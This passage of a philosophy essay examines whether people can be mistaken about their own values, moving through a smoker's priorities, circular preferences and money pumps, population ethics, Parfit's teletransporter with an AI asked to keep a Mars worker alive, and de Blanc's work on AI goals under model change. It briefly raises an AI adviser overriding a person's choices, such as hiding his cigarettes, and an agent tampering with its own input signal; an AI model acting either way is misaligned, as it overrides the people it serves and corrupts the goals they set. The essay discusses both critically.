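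It is also unclear how to apply the rule when one strong value conflicts with several weaker ones. Greif describes a lesbian who hides her sexuality. Being gay matters more to her than her religious commitments, her fear of rejection, or any other single value it conflicts with. But she can't tell, just from knowing what it means to value something, whether it matters more than all of them combined.

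Street anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote quoted in *Applications in Metaethics*, she says that putting the deepest judgments first does not introduce a new value. Her argument is that the question is what reasons this particular person has, and that we should identify a person with their strongest and most central values. The handout replies that this also assumes something about reasons, namely that they depend on who the person is. That seems right, so Street cannot get everything she needs from the concept of valuing.

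Alex may still be mistaken, though, because he may hold the missing assumption himself. If a friend asked him whether the pleasure of a cigarette should count for more than the boat, he would probably say no, and this answer is as much a part of his standpoint as his liking for cigarettes. Greif considers a similar reply and doubts that people normally have views about the order in which to consider their values. Perhaps they don't, but Alex only needs a view about which of two things matters more, and people have many such views.

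Some people have no such view about a particular conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that they ought to choose soup over salad and that they ought to choose salad over soup. They hold both judgments weakly, and neither is deeper. According to the article, constructivists must then implausibly deny that this person has any reason to eat either. However constructivists should respond, this person has not misjudged which lunch they care about most.

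### "To hell with it!"

Greif has another objection to the claim that Alex is mistaken, and it applies even if everyone agrees which of his values comes first. Suppose a friend takes Alex through the five steps and he accepts them, but then he says "To hell with it!" and decides to keep smoking indefinitely. Is he now breaching his values, or has he changed them?

If Alex has changed his values, his new standpoint gives more weight to smoking, and he does nothing wrong by its standard. Street accepts that a person can stop valuing things altogether, so she can hardly deny that Alex can stop valuing one thing. She also doesn't explain how to tell what someone values and how strongly. Greif assumes that we would normally take the person's word for it or watch what they do. Alex dismisses his health and lights a cigarette, so his words and actions both suggest that his values have changed. Since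 we could redescribe any case of misjudged priorities this way, Greif concludes that Street's theory gives her no grounds for positing such mistakes, only those that come from being misinformed.

If he is right, it is nearly correct to infer from anti-realism that principals are infallible. A principal could be wrong about what is in a bottle, but not about what matters most.

However, the outburst comes after Alex has accepted the argument. The day before, he still believed that the boat mattered more than his cigarettes, and he had not noticed that he was smoking as if it didn't. Even if he changed his values when he swore, he could still have misjudged them before then.

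Greif could reply that Alex's smoking already showed what he valued. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare held a similar view. He thought that a person who freely does one thing when they could have done another cannot have genuinely judged the other to be better. In his view, people who say otherwise either could not resist or are merely repeating other people's standards. But most people have stayed on the sofa while sincerely thinking it would be better to get up. J. L. Austin gave the example of a diner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. He succumbs to temptation, perhaps against his own principles, but he does so calmly and without losing control. If such things happen, what people do is evidence of their values but does not settle what those values are.

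### Evidence from plans, policies and regret

We can compare Alex's outburst with the rest of his life. If he swears on Friday evening but spends Saturday choosing timber for the boat, he probably still cares about it, but if he sells his tools and never misses them, he has probably stopped caring.

Michael Bratman's work on planning helps to explain why these longer patterns matter. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) considers a person who likes wine with dinner but has a policy of drinking only one glass, because a second would spoil the work they want to do afterwards. Halfway through dinner, they briefly value a second glass more highly, just this once. Bratman thinks that to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy of treating it as a justification when deciding what to do. The one-glass policy has a stronger claim to represent where the person stands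 because it organizes their thought and action over time, while the wish for a second glass guides only the present decision.

On this view, one evening of defiance would not amount to a new standpoint. But Greif's Alex decides to smoke indefinitely, which looks like a new policy. Whether he is still making a mistake depends on his other policies. If he also gives up the boat, he has changed his values, and Greif is right about him. But if he still plans his life around the boat, he is still mistaken, because the old conflict remains.

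Street, however, takes a standpoint to consist of value judgments, and policies may not be judgments. Mitchell-Yellin reports that Bratman supports this point with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the Free French. He can commit to one without judging that anyone else in his position would be mistaken to choose the other. Mitchell-Yellin replies on Street's behalf that judging something to be valuable differs from valuing it. One can think a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile and have no wish to live it. Valuing it would also involve caring about it emotionally, thinking there is reason to care in that way, and being motivated to act.

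This distinction gives a test that Greif overlooks. After his outburst, Alex may still be excited about the boat, worry when he gets out of breath, think he is right to worry, and go on saving money for timber. An observer can tell from these psychological facts whether he still has the value, without assuming that he ought to value anything in particular. But the facts don't show that a long-standing value should outrank the one he acts on tonight. Bratman's claim that lasting policies speak for the person resembles Street's claim that stronger values are more truly a person's own, and it needs a similar assumption.

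Bratman is cautious about that assumption. Someone who always put an old policy ahead of their present view would be guilty of what he calls "policy worship". He thinks there is only a presumption in favour of the policy, which a present preference normally overrides. In the wine case, the present preference loses some of its authority because the person knows they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. People who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later, so they have a reason to take that future regret into account. Lenman's *The Politics of the Self* quotes a stronger statement by the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who described consistency as not accepting now what we will later be unwilling to stand by.

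But regret is ambiguous evidence of an earlier mistake. Greif imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having belonged to it. If he suppressed a real commitment to kindness and equality at the time, he may have been wrong by his own standards. If he had no such commitment and no false beliefs, constructivism implies that he had no conclusive reason to leave and that his regret is misplaced. Greif treats this as an objection to constructivism, and many people will agree with him. By the same reasoning, if Alex is too breathless to sail at 74 and regrets having smoked, his regret reveals an earlier mistake only if he already cared enough about sailing when he smoked.

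A change of values can itself be a failure. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. He points out that people who give in often change their minds at that moment about what would be best. Suppose Alex resolved to stop smoking because he expected evenings when he would no longer see the point. If he changes his mind on such an evening without having learned anything new, he does what he made the resolution to prevent, so we can criticize the change by a standard he set himself.

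These replies answer Greif's claim that nobody can tell a breach from a change, but they leave some cases undecided. If Alex neglects the boat but can't bring himself to sell the timber, there may be no fact about whether he still values the boat enough for his smoking to be a mistake.

### Telling a principal what they care about most

Greif accepts that, on Street's theory, others could know Alex's reasons better than he does if they knew more about his standpoint or the relevant facts. An adviser, human or AI, can therefore tell him "this is not what you care about most" without believing in objective values. But the adviser could be wrong about what Alex values, what follows from those values, or whether he has changed his mind.

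An adviser that looked only at what Alex buys would repeat Hare's mistake and count every packet of cigarettes as proof of what he values. One that relied only on what he says might mistake a daydream about building a boat for a plan, when he only admires people who build them. The adviser should therefore give Alex its evidence along with its conclusion. It could point out that he has saved for the boat for six years and turned down a job that would have left him no time to build it, and ask whether he considers the boat when he decides to smoke. Alex can then correct what the adviser has got wrong about him, which would be harder if it only told him his true priorities.

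If Alex says he has changed, the adviser can't refute him by citing his old plans. It can ask whether he is also giving up the boat, and watch what he does over the following months. An AI system with a complete record of what he used to want might be especially prone to policy worship on his behalf, holding him to a standpoint he has left. Even if the system is right about his priorities, that would not by itself justify hiding his cigarettes, because he may also value making such decisions himself, and that value is part of his standpoint too.

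An adviser can also make a false claim come true. Greif points out that someone who wrongly concludes that one of their values is incorrect, and abandons it, has a new standpoint from which different reasons follow. After a few such errors, different things may be right for them. Greif thinks this makes it hard to take morality seriously on Street's theory. Such errors are also a practical danger for anyone who relies on advice. Suppose an adviser wrongly persuades Alex that the boat was just a fantasy, and he stops caring about it. His remaining values may then be consistent with one another and with smoking. Someone who tested them against one another would find no mistake, and would have to look at how the adviser had persuaded him to find it.

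## Circular preferences about holidays and populations: inconsistency

Alex's judgment about cigarettes fails because he cares more about other things, but preferences can also conflict without any one of them being clearly at fault. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to New York and a travel agent offers exchanges for $10 each. She pays to swap New York for Los Angeles, then Los Angeles for San Francisco, then San Francisco for New York. She now has her original ticket and $30 less, and the agent can offer her the same exchanges again.

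Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and many use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational. None of Francene's trades looks foolish on its own. She isn't misinformed about the cities, and each time she gets a ticket she prefers to the one she gives up. But she would rather have kept her $30, and she has spent it to end up with the ticket she started with. In Carlsmith's example, if she thought about how she loses money this way, she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third.

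Sensible people can end up with circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500, but the higher pay when the difference is $1,000. Each comparison is reasonable, and the circle appears only when someone puts all three together.

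### Can Francene protect herself?

Francene could think ahead if the agent had to tell her about all three offers in advance. Gustafsson insists on this condition because even a rational person can lose money to someone who knows more than they do. She can then work backwards from the last offer. If she held the San Francisco ticket, she would pay to exchange it for New York, so accepting San Francisco means ending up with New York and $30 less. She would rather keep Los Angeles, so she accepts the first trade and refuses the second, and has paid $10 for a ticket she prefers to her old one.

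The agent can get round this by changing the offers. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as Francene accepts one:

1. Pay $10 and keep the New York ticket.
2. Exchange New York for San Francisco, free of charge.
3. Exchange New York for Los Angeles, free of charge.

If Francene reached the last offer, she would accept it, because she prefers Los Angeles to New York. So if she refused San Francisco, she would end up in Los Angeles, which she likes less, and she would therefore accept San Francisco. If she refused to pay, then, she would end up with San Francisco, and she would rather have New York and $10 less. So she pays $10 for the New York ticket, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. If her preferences stay circular however much money comes with the tickets, a longer series of offers can raise the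 payment above $1,000,000.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* had already described a pump that works on people who think ahead. That pump needs a persistent exploiter, and it assumes that a person who had just chosen irrationally would still trust herself to choose rationally afterwards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to repair this second weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Their Upfront Money Pump doesn't need the assumption, because each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading.

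Francene could instead decide at the start to keep her New York ticket and then stick to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all:

- Francene follows the plan even when she prefers not to. He thinks it irrational to choose against one's own preference, all things considered.
- She changes her preferences to fit the plan. This saves her money, but she has given up the circle, which is what the money-pump argument says she should do.
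- Once she has a plan, she becomes unable to break it. Gustafsson replies that people who make plans can still break them.
- She keeps her preferences about cities but has a higher-order preference for steadfastness, which wins. Then it should have counted among her overall preferences from the start.
- She cares about sticking to the plan, so that getting Los Angeles by breaking it is a worse outcome for her. He thinks it irrational to care about a past decision for its own sake.
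- She follows the plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help, because at the last offer she does prefer to depart from it.

The weak point is his objection to following a plan against one's later preferences. Carlsmith doesn't accept the objection in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, and many people would agree with him. Alex's resolution to stop smoking, for example, would be useless if he had to drop it whenever he wanted a cigarette. So if Francene sticks to her plan, she may keep her money without being irrational.

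She still has a problem. Suppose the agent offers her any one of the three tickets for free. Whichever she takes, she leaves behind one she prefers. She can adopt a plan, but she can't use her preferences among the cities to choose which one. This would be true even if nobody tried to exploit her, and it seems to explain what is wrong with her preferences better than the lost $30 does.

A cruder defence is to refuse all trades, or at least any trade that would complete a circle. This also protects her money, but she may have to pass up exchanges she would like. Gustafsson adds that if she really prefers Los Angeles to New York, she must be willing to pay something for it, even if only a cent. He also thinks it doesn't matter how likely she is to meet an agent who would exploit her, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck. Carlsmith imagines an anti-realist who estimates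 how much her circular preferences will cost her over a lifetime, finds that it isn't much, and decides that she would gain more by going for a jog or practising public speaking. This anti-realist has a point if losing money is the only problem with circular preferences.

### Circles that disappear on a closer look

Some people who trade their way back to what they started with have made no mistake. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone pays to swap a circus ticket for an opera ticket, learns that the star singer is ill, and pays to swap back. They lost money because they got new information, and their preferences were never circular.

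In other cases, the descriptions of a person's options leave out a difference between them. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person may think staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is visiting Rome. If so, "staying at home" describes two different outcomes, and the preferences are not circular.

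Anyone could use this move to explain away any circle. Francene could say that Los Angeles is a different holiday when she has turned down New York for it. Gustafsson therefore allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Anti-realists may not want to rely on a standard for what it is rational to care about, but they can ask Francene whether she cares. If she says that turning down New York doesn't change how she feels about Los Angeles, the redescription doesn't help her.

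### The same structure in population ethics

Francene could give up one of her preferences without much regret. In population ethics, which is about how many people there should be and how well off, people hold each of the conflicting judgments much more firmly. The best-known conflict is the mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. It compares three populations. The numbers measure how good each life is for the person living it, and any life above zero is worth living.

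| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 1 billion people at 100 and 1 billion at 10 | 110 billion | 55 |
| B | 2 billion people at 60 | 120 billion | 60 |

The extra people in A+ take nothing from the others. They have modest lives that they are glad to have. Many people make the following judgments:

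- A+ is no worse than A, because it only adds lives that are worth living.
- B is better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
- B is worse than A, because nobody in B has a life nearly as good as everyone has in A.

If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, it seems to follow that A is better than A+. This inference relies on transitivity, the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. But the conclusion contradicts the judgment that adding the extra people makes things no worse.

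Only the judgment about adding people uses the phrase "no worse". This is weaker than "better", since someone might think that populations of such different sizes can't be ranked precisely. So these judgments don't quite form a circle like Francene's. Someone who holds them would pay to move from A+ to B and from B to A. They might accept a free move from A to A+, but an exploiter couldn't count on it because they have no reason to seek one. Gustafsson calls such money pumps "non-forcing".

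The preferences become circular if the original billion people in A+ are at 101 instead of 100. Carlsmith uses a principle called Benign Addition, under which improving the life of everyone who exists and also adding people whose lives are worth living makes things better. By this principle, A+ is now better than A. B is still better than A+, and many people still think A is better than B.

Someone who accepts that B is better than A can repeat the reasoning until they reach what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up of a vast number of lives barely worth living. Carlsmith pictures these as the lives of slightly happy lizards. He points out that the problem extends beyond creating people. A parallel argument about the length of one life leads to the conclusion that a person should turn down a wonderful human life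 to live for an immense time as a slightly happy lizard.

The trouble doesn't depend on Parfit's particular numbers. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems about population ethics. One of them shows that no transitive ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
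- Dominance addition: if everyone becomes better off and any number of people with lives worth living come into existence as well, the result is at least as good as before.
- Inequality aversion: if enough badly off people exist alongside a well-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to be at one level slightly above that of the badly off.
- Quality: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, in which every life is barely worth living.

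We can see why by starting with the excellent population that the quality condition requires. If we make everyone in it slightly better off and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, the result is at least as good, by dominance addition. By inequality aversion, it is also at least as good if everyone instead has an equally good life, only slightly better than the lives of the added people and still barely worth living. If we then make everyone a tiny bit better off, the result is better still, by egalitarian dominance. This population of lives barely worth living is therefore better than the excellent one, which the quality condition rules out.

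Anyone who finds all four conditions convincing and also accepts transitivity must be wrong about something, because no set of preferences can fit everything they believe. This is true even if there is no fact about which population is best.

### Do people think their own inconsistencies are mistakes?

The statistician Leonard Savage once reversed one of his preferences and said he had corrected an error. He accepted that in one important sense preferences can't be in error, because they are subjective, but thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote this remark and test whether other people also see some of their own choices as mistakes.

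Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six rules of choice, including transitivity, and decided whether to let each one determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged. Any of these decisions could affect how much they earned.

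About 85% of participants selected any given rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered a deliberately unappealing opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% selected these. But people who had selected a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

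| Rules in conflict with choices | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity only (41 conflicts) | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite rules (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six rules, they usually decided that their choices were wrong, not the rule. With the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule, so they weren't just obeying whatever rule they were shown. The results were less clear in an online version with 500 participants, which tested only the independence rule. Under this rule, mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shouldn't change which of the two you prefer. People changed their choices in 31% of conflicts, dropped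 the rule in 24%, and left 40% unresolved.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without first asking them to endorse rules. They presented the same choices in different ways, then showed the students pairs of answers that didn't match and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students with circular preferences could rank the options or decline to. The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the procedure.

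Before the experiment, more than half of those 237 students said they could imagine having circular preferences among three prizes on a game show. But when asked to reconsider their answers, they revised their circular preferences towards consistency 72.9% of the time, and their mismatched answers 46.0% of the time. As a check, the researchers also asked them to reconsider answers that already matched, and they changed only 1.9% of these. By the end of the second session, the share of possible circles that appeared in their choices had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

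When the students revised their choices, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, but the second is weaker evidence of an earlier mistake, because someone whose preferences change under questioning may not have been wrong before. The students also kept one kind of inconsistency. In principle, an option they had already turned down shouldn't affect how they choose between the remaining options, but it did in about 14% of the cases where it could have, both at the start and at the end.

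Later experiments give mixed evidence about how far these findings extend. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 participants. The replication tested the rule that someone who would choose one lottery out of three should still choose it when one of the others is removed. They confirmed that people want to follow the six rules, but concluded that people regard violations as mistakes only for this rule and transitivity. They suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognize violations even when someone points them out.

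Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) found less support for the rules in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the unappealing opposite rules, whose inclusion might have made the ordinary rules look better than they are, and let everyone revise their choices whether or not they had endorsed a rule. They also used lotteries that give people a motive to break the rules. For example, one lottery has slightly better overall chances than another, but a fifth of the time it pays nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that regret may prefer the lottery with worse chances. Of the violations the researchers could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

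The two 2026 studies therefore conflict over transitivity, and the choice of lotteries may explain part of the difference. If people care about regret, losing a lottery is a different outcome when the other lottery would have paid well, just as staying at home is different when the alternative is a trip to the mountains. Their preferences may then be less circular than they appear. People who have no such reason for their circular preferences mostly abandon them once they notice. But all these experiments involve money, and people may give up a choice between lotteries much more easily than a conviction about which lives are worth creating.

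### Is consistency just one value among others?

An anti-realist can accept all this and still refuse to change. They may say that some people like their values to be tidy, but others care more about other things. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* gives this attitude some support. Moral philosophers often revise their intuitions to make them consistent, simple and explanatory. This makes sense if intuitions are evidence about moral facts, because a good theory can then identify the misleading ones, as in science. Zhao argues that if there are no such facts, the practice may have no justification.

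Carlsmith thinks this is right about some kinds of tidiness but wrong about contradictions. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, so someone who decides to do both has no policy at all, not even one that puts other values ahead of consistency. The same is true of someone who resolves to always give everyone equal consideration and also to be especially helpful to friends. When a friend and a stranger eventually need help at the same time, this person will break one of the resolutions, even if they say they don't mind being inconsistent.

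Circular preferences are different, because a person can act on them. Francene can choose New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles, and Los Angeles over New York whenever someone offers her two tickets. But she may run into contradictions if she applies her preferences more widely. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. They can choose between a coin toss that gives them an apple or a pear and one that gives them an orange or a grape. The first toss seems better, because they prefer an apple to an orange and a pear to a grape. But the second seems better if we match the prizes the other way, because they prefer a grape to an apple and an orange to a pear. They can't prefer each toss to the other, so they have to give up either their circular preferences or this natural way of comparing gambles.

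Carlsmith thinks defenders of money pumps overlook what people lose when they make circular preferences consistent. The defenders describe the change as free money, but each preference in the circle was real, and whichever ticket Francene keeps, she acts against one of them. This hardly matters for a holiday. But for someone who thinks that Benign Addition is obviously true and that a world of lizards is obviously worse than a world of flourishing people, giving up either judgment is a serious loss, and saving a few dollars doesn't make up for it. Carlsmith mentions that the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the Repugnant Conclusion by saying he could always just stay with the smaller, happier population. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can force an anti-realist to prefer the lizards.

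So people might weigh transitivity against their other values, but not strict consistency, since no one can have both sides of a contradiction. If someone understands what their circular preferences commit them to, can say why they care about each one, and still wants to keep them, it is hard to find a standard of their own by which they are mistaken. Francene is different because she would straighten out her preferences if she thought about them.

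### Giovanni and the drowning child

People who agree that they are inconsistent still have to decide what to change. Carlsmith's example is Giovanni, who has three convictions about a case that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save your expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
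- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Giovanni can learn this without learning anything new about ponds, suits or charities. If he had to give one up, he would give up the claim that there is no relevant difference. Singer keeps that claim and concludes that we ought to give the money. Someone could also become consistent by deciding that it is fine to let the nearby child drown. So proving to Giovanni that his convictions conflict doesn't prove that he must donate.

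Giovanni's inclination is some evidence of what he cares about most, but it could also be mistaken. If there is a difference between the cases, he should be able to say what it is and accept what follows. Suppose he says it is distance. We can ask him to imagine a button that would save a child on another continent and ruin his suit. If he thinks he would have to press it, distance isn't the difference. Suppose he then says many other people could save the distant child. We can ask him to imagine ten strangers standing idle around the pond. If he would still have to wade in, that isn't the difference either. A better answer might be that children rarely drown in front of him, while appeals for distant children never stop, and that no one has to give without limit. If he still believes this after considering similar cases, he has found a difference he accepts. If every suggestion fails, he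 has reason to think he gave up the wrong conviction.

Preferences about populations can be tested in the same way, but resolving one conflict tends to create another. Cindy, another of Carlsmith's characters, is an average utilitarian, so she wants average welfare to be as high as possible. She can therefore reject the judgment that A+ is no worse than A, because the extra billion people lower the average from 100 to 55. But if we instead add to A 100 million people whose suffering puts their welfare at −50, the average falls only to about 86. Cindy then has to say that it is better to create 100 million people in misery than a billion who are glad to be alive. In Carlsmith's example, she would move to total utilitarianism once she learned more about such implications. She would then have to accept that B is better than A, and that some world of lizards is better than both.

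## An order to be kept alive by copying: confused concepts

Giovanni's convictions conflict, but he knows what he means by a child, a pond and a suit. Other people make requests that have no single clear meaning. Suppose Helen works alone at a research station on Mars. On her first day she told the AI system that runs it, "Whatever happens, make sure I survive." A year later the station is losing air, and no ship can reach her in time. The only option left is a machine that records the state of every cell in her body, destroys it, and sends the record to Earth, where another machine builds an exact copy of her body out of new matter. Would the system be obeying her if it started the machine?

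The machine comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a traveller on Earth presses a green button, loses consciousness, and seems to wake a moment later on Mars with that morning's shaving cut still on his lip. Some readers think this is just a fast way to travel. Others think the traveller dies when he presses the button, and the man on Mars is someone else who is exactly like him. Parfit writes in *The Unimportance of Identity* that, on their view, anyone who used the machine would be making "a terrible mistake".

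Some years later, the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. A new scanner has recorded his body without destroying it, but has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. He talks by video to his healthy copy on Mars, who promises to look after his children and finish the book he is writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The copy clearly seems to be someone else, since he feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. But the scanner made him in the same way as before, and the only difference is that the original is still alive.

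Parfit distinguishes qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical without being numerically identical. Helen knows that the copy will be exactly like her, but she wants to know whether it will be her. Her concept of survival may not determine the answer, for any of three reasons.

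### A concept that applies to nothing

Helen may think of herself as something separate from her brain, body and experiences, such as a soul, which will either arrive on Earth or not. Parfit is a reductionist about persons. He thinks a person's continued existence just consists in more particular facts about their body and brain, or about their memories, intentions and character, and that there is no further fact about whether the person is still there.

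*Utah State Magazine* compares the case to a poker club that has met every month for more than 50 years and whose members have all changed. Is it the same club? Anyone who knows the history of its meetings and members has nothing left to find out, and the sensible answer is that it is and it isn't. Parfit (1987) calls this sort of question about a person "an empty question".

If he is right, and Helen means that her soul must survive, her concept is empty and nothing can carry out her order. The machine won't bring a soul to Earth, but she had no soul to keep when she slept last night either.

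Bernard Williams thought that questions about our own survival can't be like the question about the club. According to Pomona College's *Parfit's Teletransporter Notes for November 20*, he asked people to try to think of it as indeterminate whether they will have some future person's experiences. He thought they couldn't do it, and concluded that there must always be a definite answer.

But people may be unable to imagine things that are possible. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit discusses patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of their brains. One patient held a pipe in his left hand, out of sight, and had to write with that hand what it was. He slowly wrote "PI". Then the writing sped up and became "PENCIL", apparently because the other half of his brain had guessed the word and taken over. The hand then crossed out the last letters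 and drew a pipe. Parfit concludes that such patients have two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other. He thinks that "one divided mind" and "two minds" are just two descriptions of the same outcome. These cases suggest that we shouldn't rely too much on our inability to imagine something about our own minds, though they don't refute Williams, who was asking what a person can expect to experience.

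### One word for two kinds of continuity

Helen may not believe in souls. By "survive" she may just mean continuing to exist in whatever way she has so far. But her brain and body have continued to exist, and so have her memories, plans and character. Each kind of continuity corresponds to a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. What Parfit calls the Physical Criterion requires that enough of the person's brain continue to exist and be the brain of a living person. The Psychological Criterion requires continuity of memory, intention and the like, with the right kind of cause.

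Helen's brain and her psychology have always continued together, so she has never had to say which one she meant by being kept alive. The machine preserves her psychology but destroys her brain, so starting it would keep her alive in one sense of her order and kill her in the other. The psychological sense is itself ambiguous, because its defenders disagree about whether psychological continuity must have its normal cause, a living brain, or whether any reliable cause, or any cause at all, is enough.

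Helen's order is ambiguous in an unusual way. She can't clear it up by remembering what she had in mind, because she had both things in mind and did not distinguish them. By contrast, a friend who asks Helen to meet her at the bank knows whether she means the riverbank or the building.

Parfit quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's warning against supposing that words have some logical force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit replies that imaginary cases provoke strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. But strong beliefs don't show that Helen's word had a settled meaning. Someone who hears the first half of Parfit's story may feel sure that the traveller arrives on Mars, then hear the second half and feel just as sure that he never left.

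### One original and two copies

Suppose stations on Earth and on the Moon both receive the record and both build a copy. Helen might believe all of the following:

- Anyone who wakes up from the machine with all my memories and my character is me.
- If two people are both me, they are the same person.
- A woman on Earth and a woman on the Moon who can't feel each other's pain are not the same person.

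These cannot all be true once there are two copies. MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lists the options in such a case: the original survives as one of the two, as neither, or as both. If Helen is one of them, nothing explains why she isn't the other. If she is neither, she has died because a second machine worked, although either copy would have been her if it had been the only one. If she is both, one person is in two places and is unaware of half her experiences. The problem arises because a person can be identical with only one person but psychologically continuous with several, as Parfit (1993) explains in *The indeterminacy of identity*.

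Thinking of survival as physical continuity doesn't avoid the problem, because surgeons might one day transplant the two halves of a brain into two bodies. Parfit therefore includes in his statement of the Physical Criterion a condition that the continuity must not branch. A similar rule would make Helen's beliefs consistent, but her survival on Earth would then depend on whether a technician on the Moon switches on another machine.

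### Why more information would not help

When the gin drinker learns that the bottle contains petrol, he still wants gin and knows what to look for. Even Alfred, who loves a robot puppy, could find a puppy that feels something. But Helen has no false belief about what the machine does, and even with a complete description of it, she would not know whether to use it. In his earlier article *Personal Identity*, Parfit says that in some cases we know the answer to every other question and still have no idea how to answer the one about identity.

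She also couldn't learn anything by asking people who have used the machine. Parfit's traveller is reassured when his wife, who has often used it, grins at his nerves. But an exact copy of his wife would also grin and sincerely say that she had arrived safely.

Belief in a soul may be false, and Parfit does say that some of our beliefs about ourselves are false. But correcting this one would leave Helen in a worse position than the gin drinker, because she would lose the thing she wanted to preserve and still not know what to want instead. If her concept is ambiguous, she need not believe anything false. She has just never asked herself a certain question. If it is inconsistent, she can find this out by thinking, as Giovanni did. Giovanni could give up one conviction and keep the rest of his moral vocabulary, but Helen has to change what she means by a word she relies on in her will, her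 promises and most of her plans.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

AI researchers have met the same problem in machines. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology, the objects and states it uses to model the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

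One could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent whose only goal concerns a signal may tamper with it. Similarly, if Helen's order meant only that someone must wake up feeling that she had survived, any copy would satisfy it.

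De Blanc's own method is to construct a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent values a new state by looking up the old states that correspond to it:

value of a new state = sum over old states of (probability that the new state corresponds to the old one × value of the old one)

A program finds the map by looking for the closest match in structure between the two models. It translates a state from one model into the other, predicts there what an action would do, translates the result back, and compares it with the first model's prediction. It does this in both directions, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. It then adjusts the map to make the total discrepancy as small as it can.

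He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five squares. The table shows the map his program found and the values that follow from it. The last column is for a goal de Blanc doesn't discuss, standing on the third square from the left.

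| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
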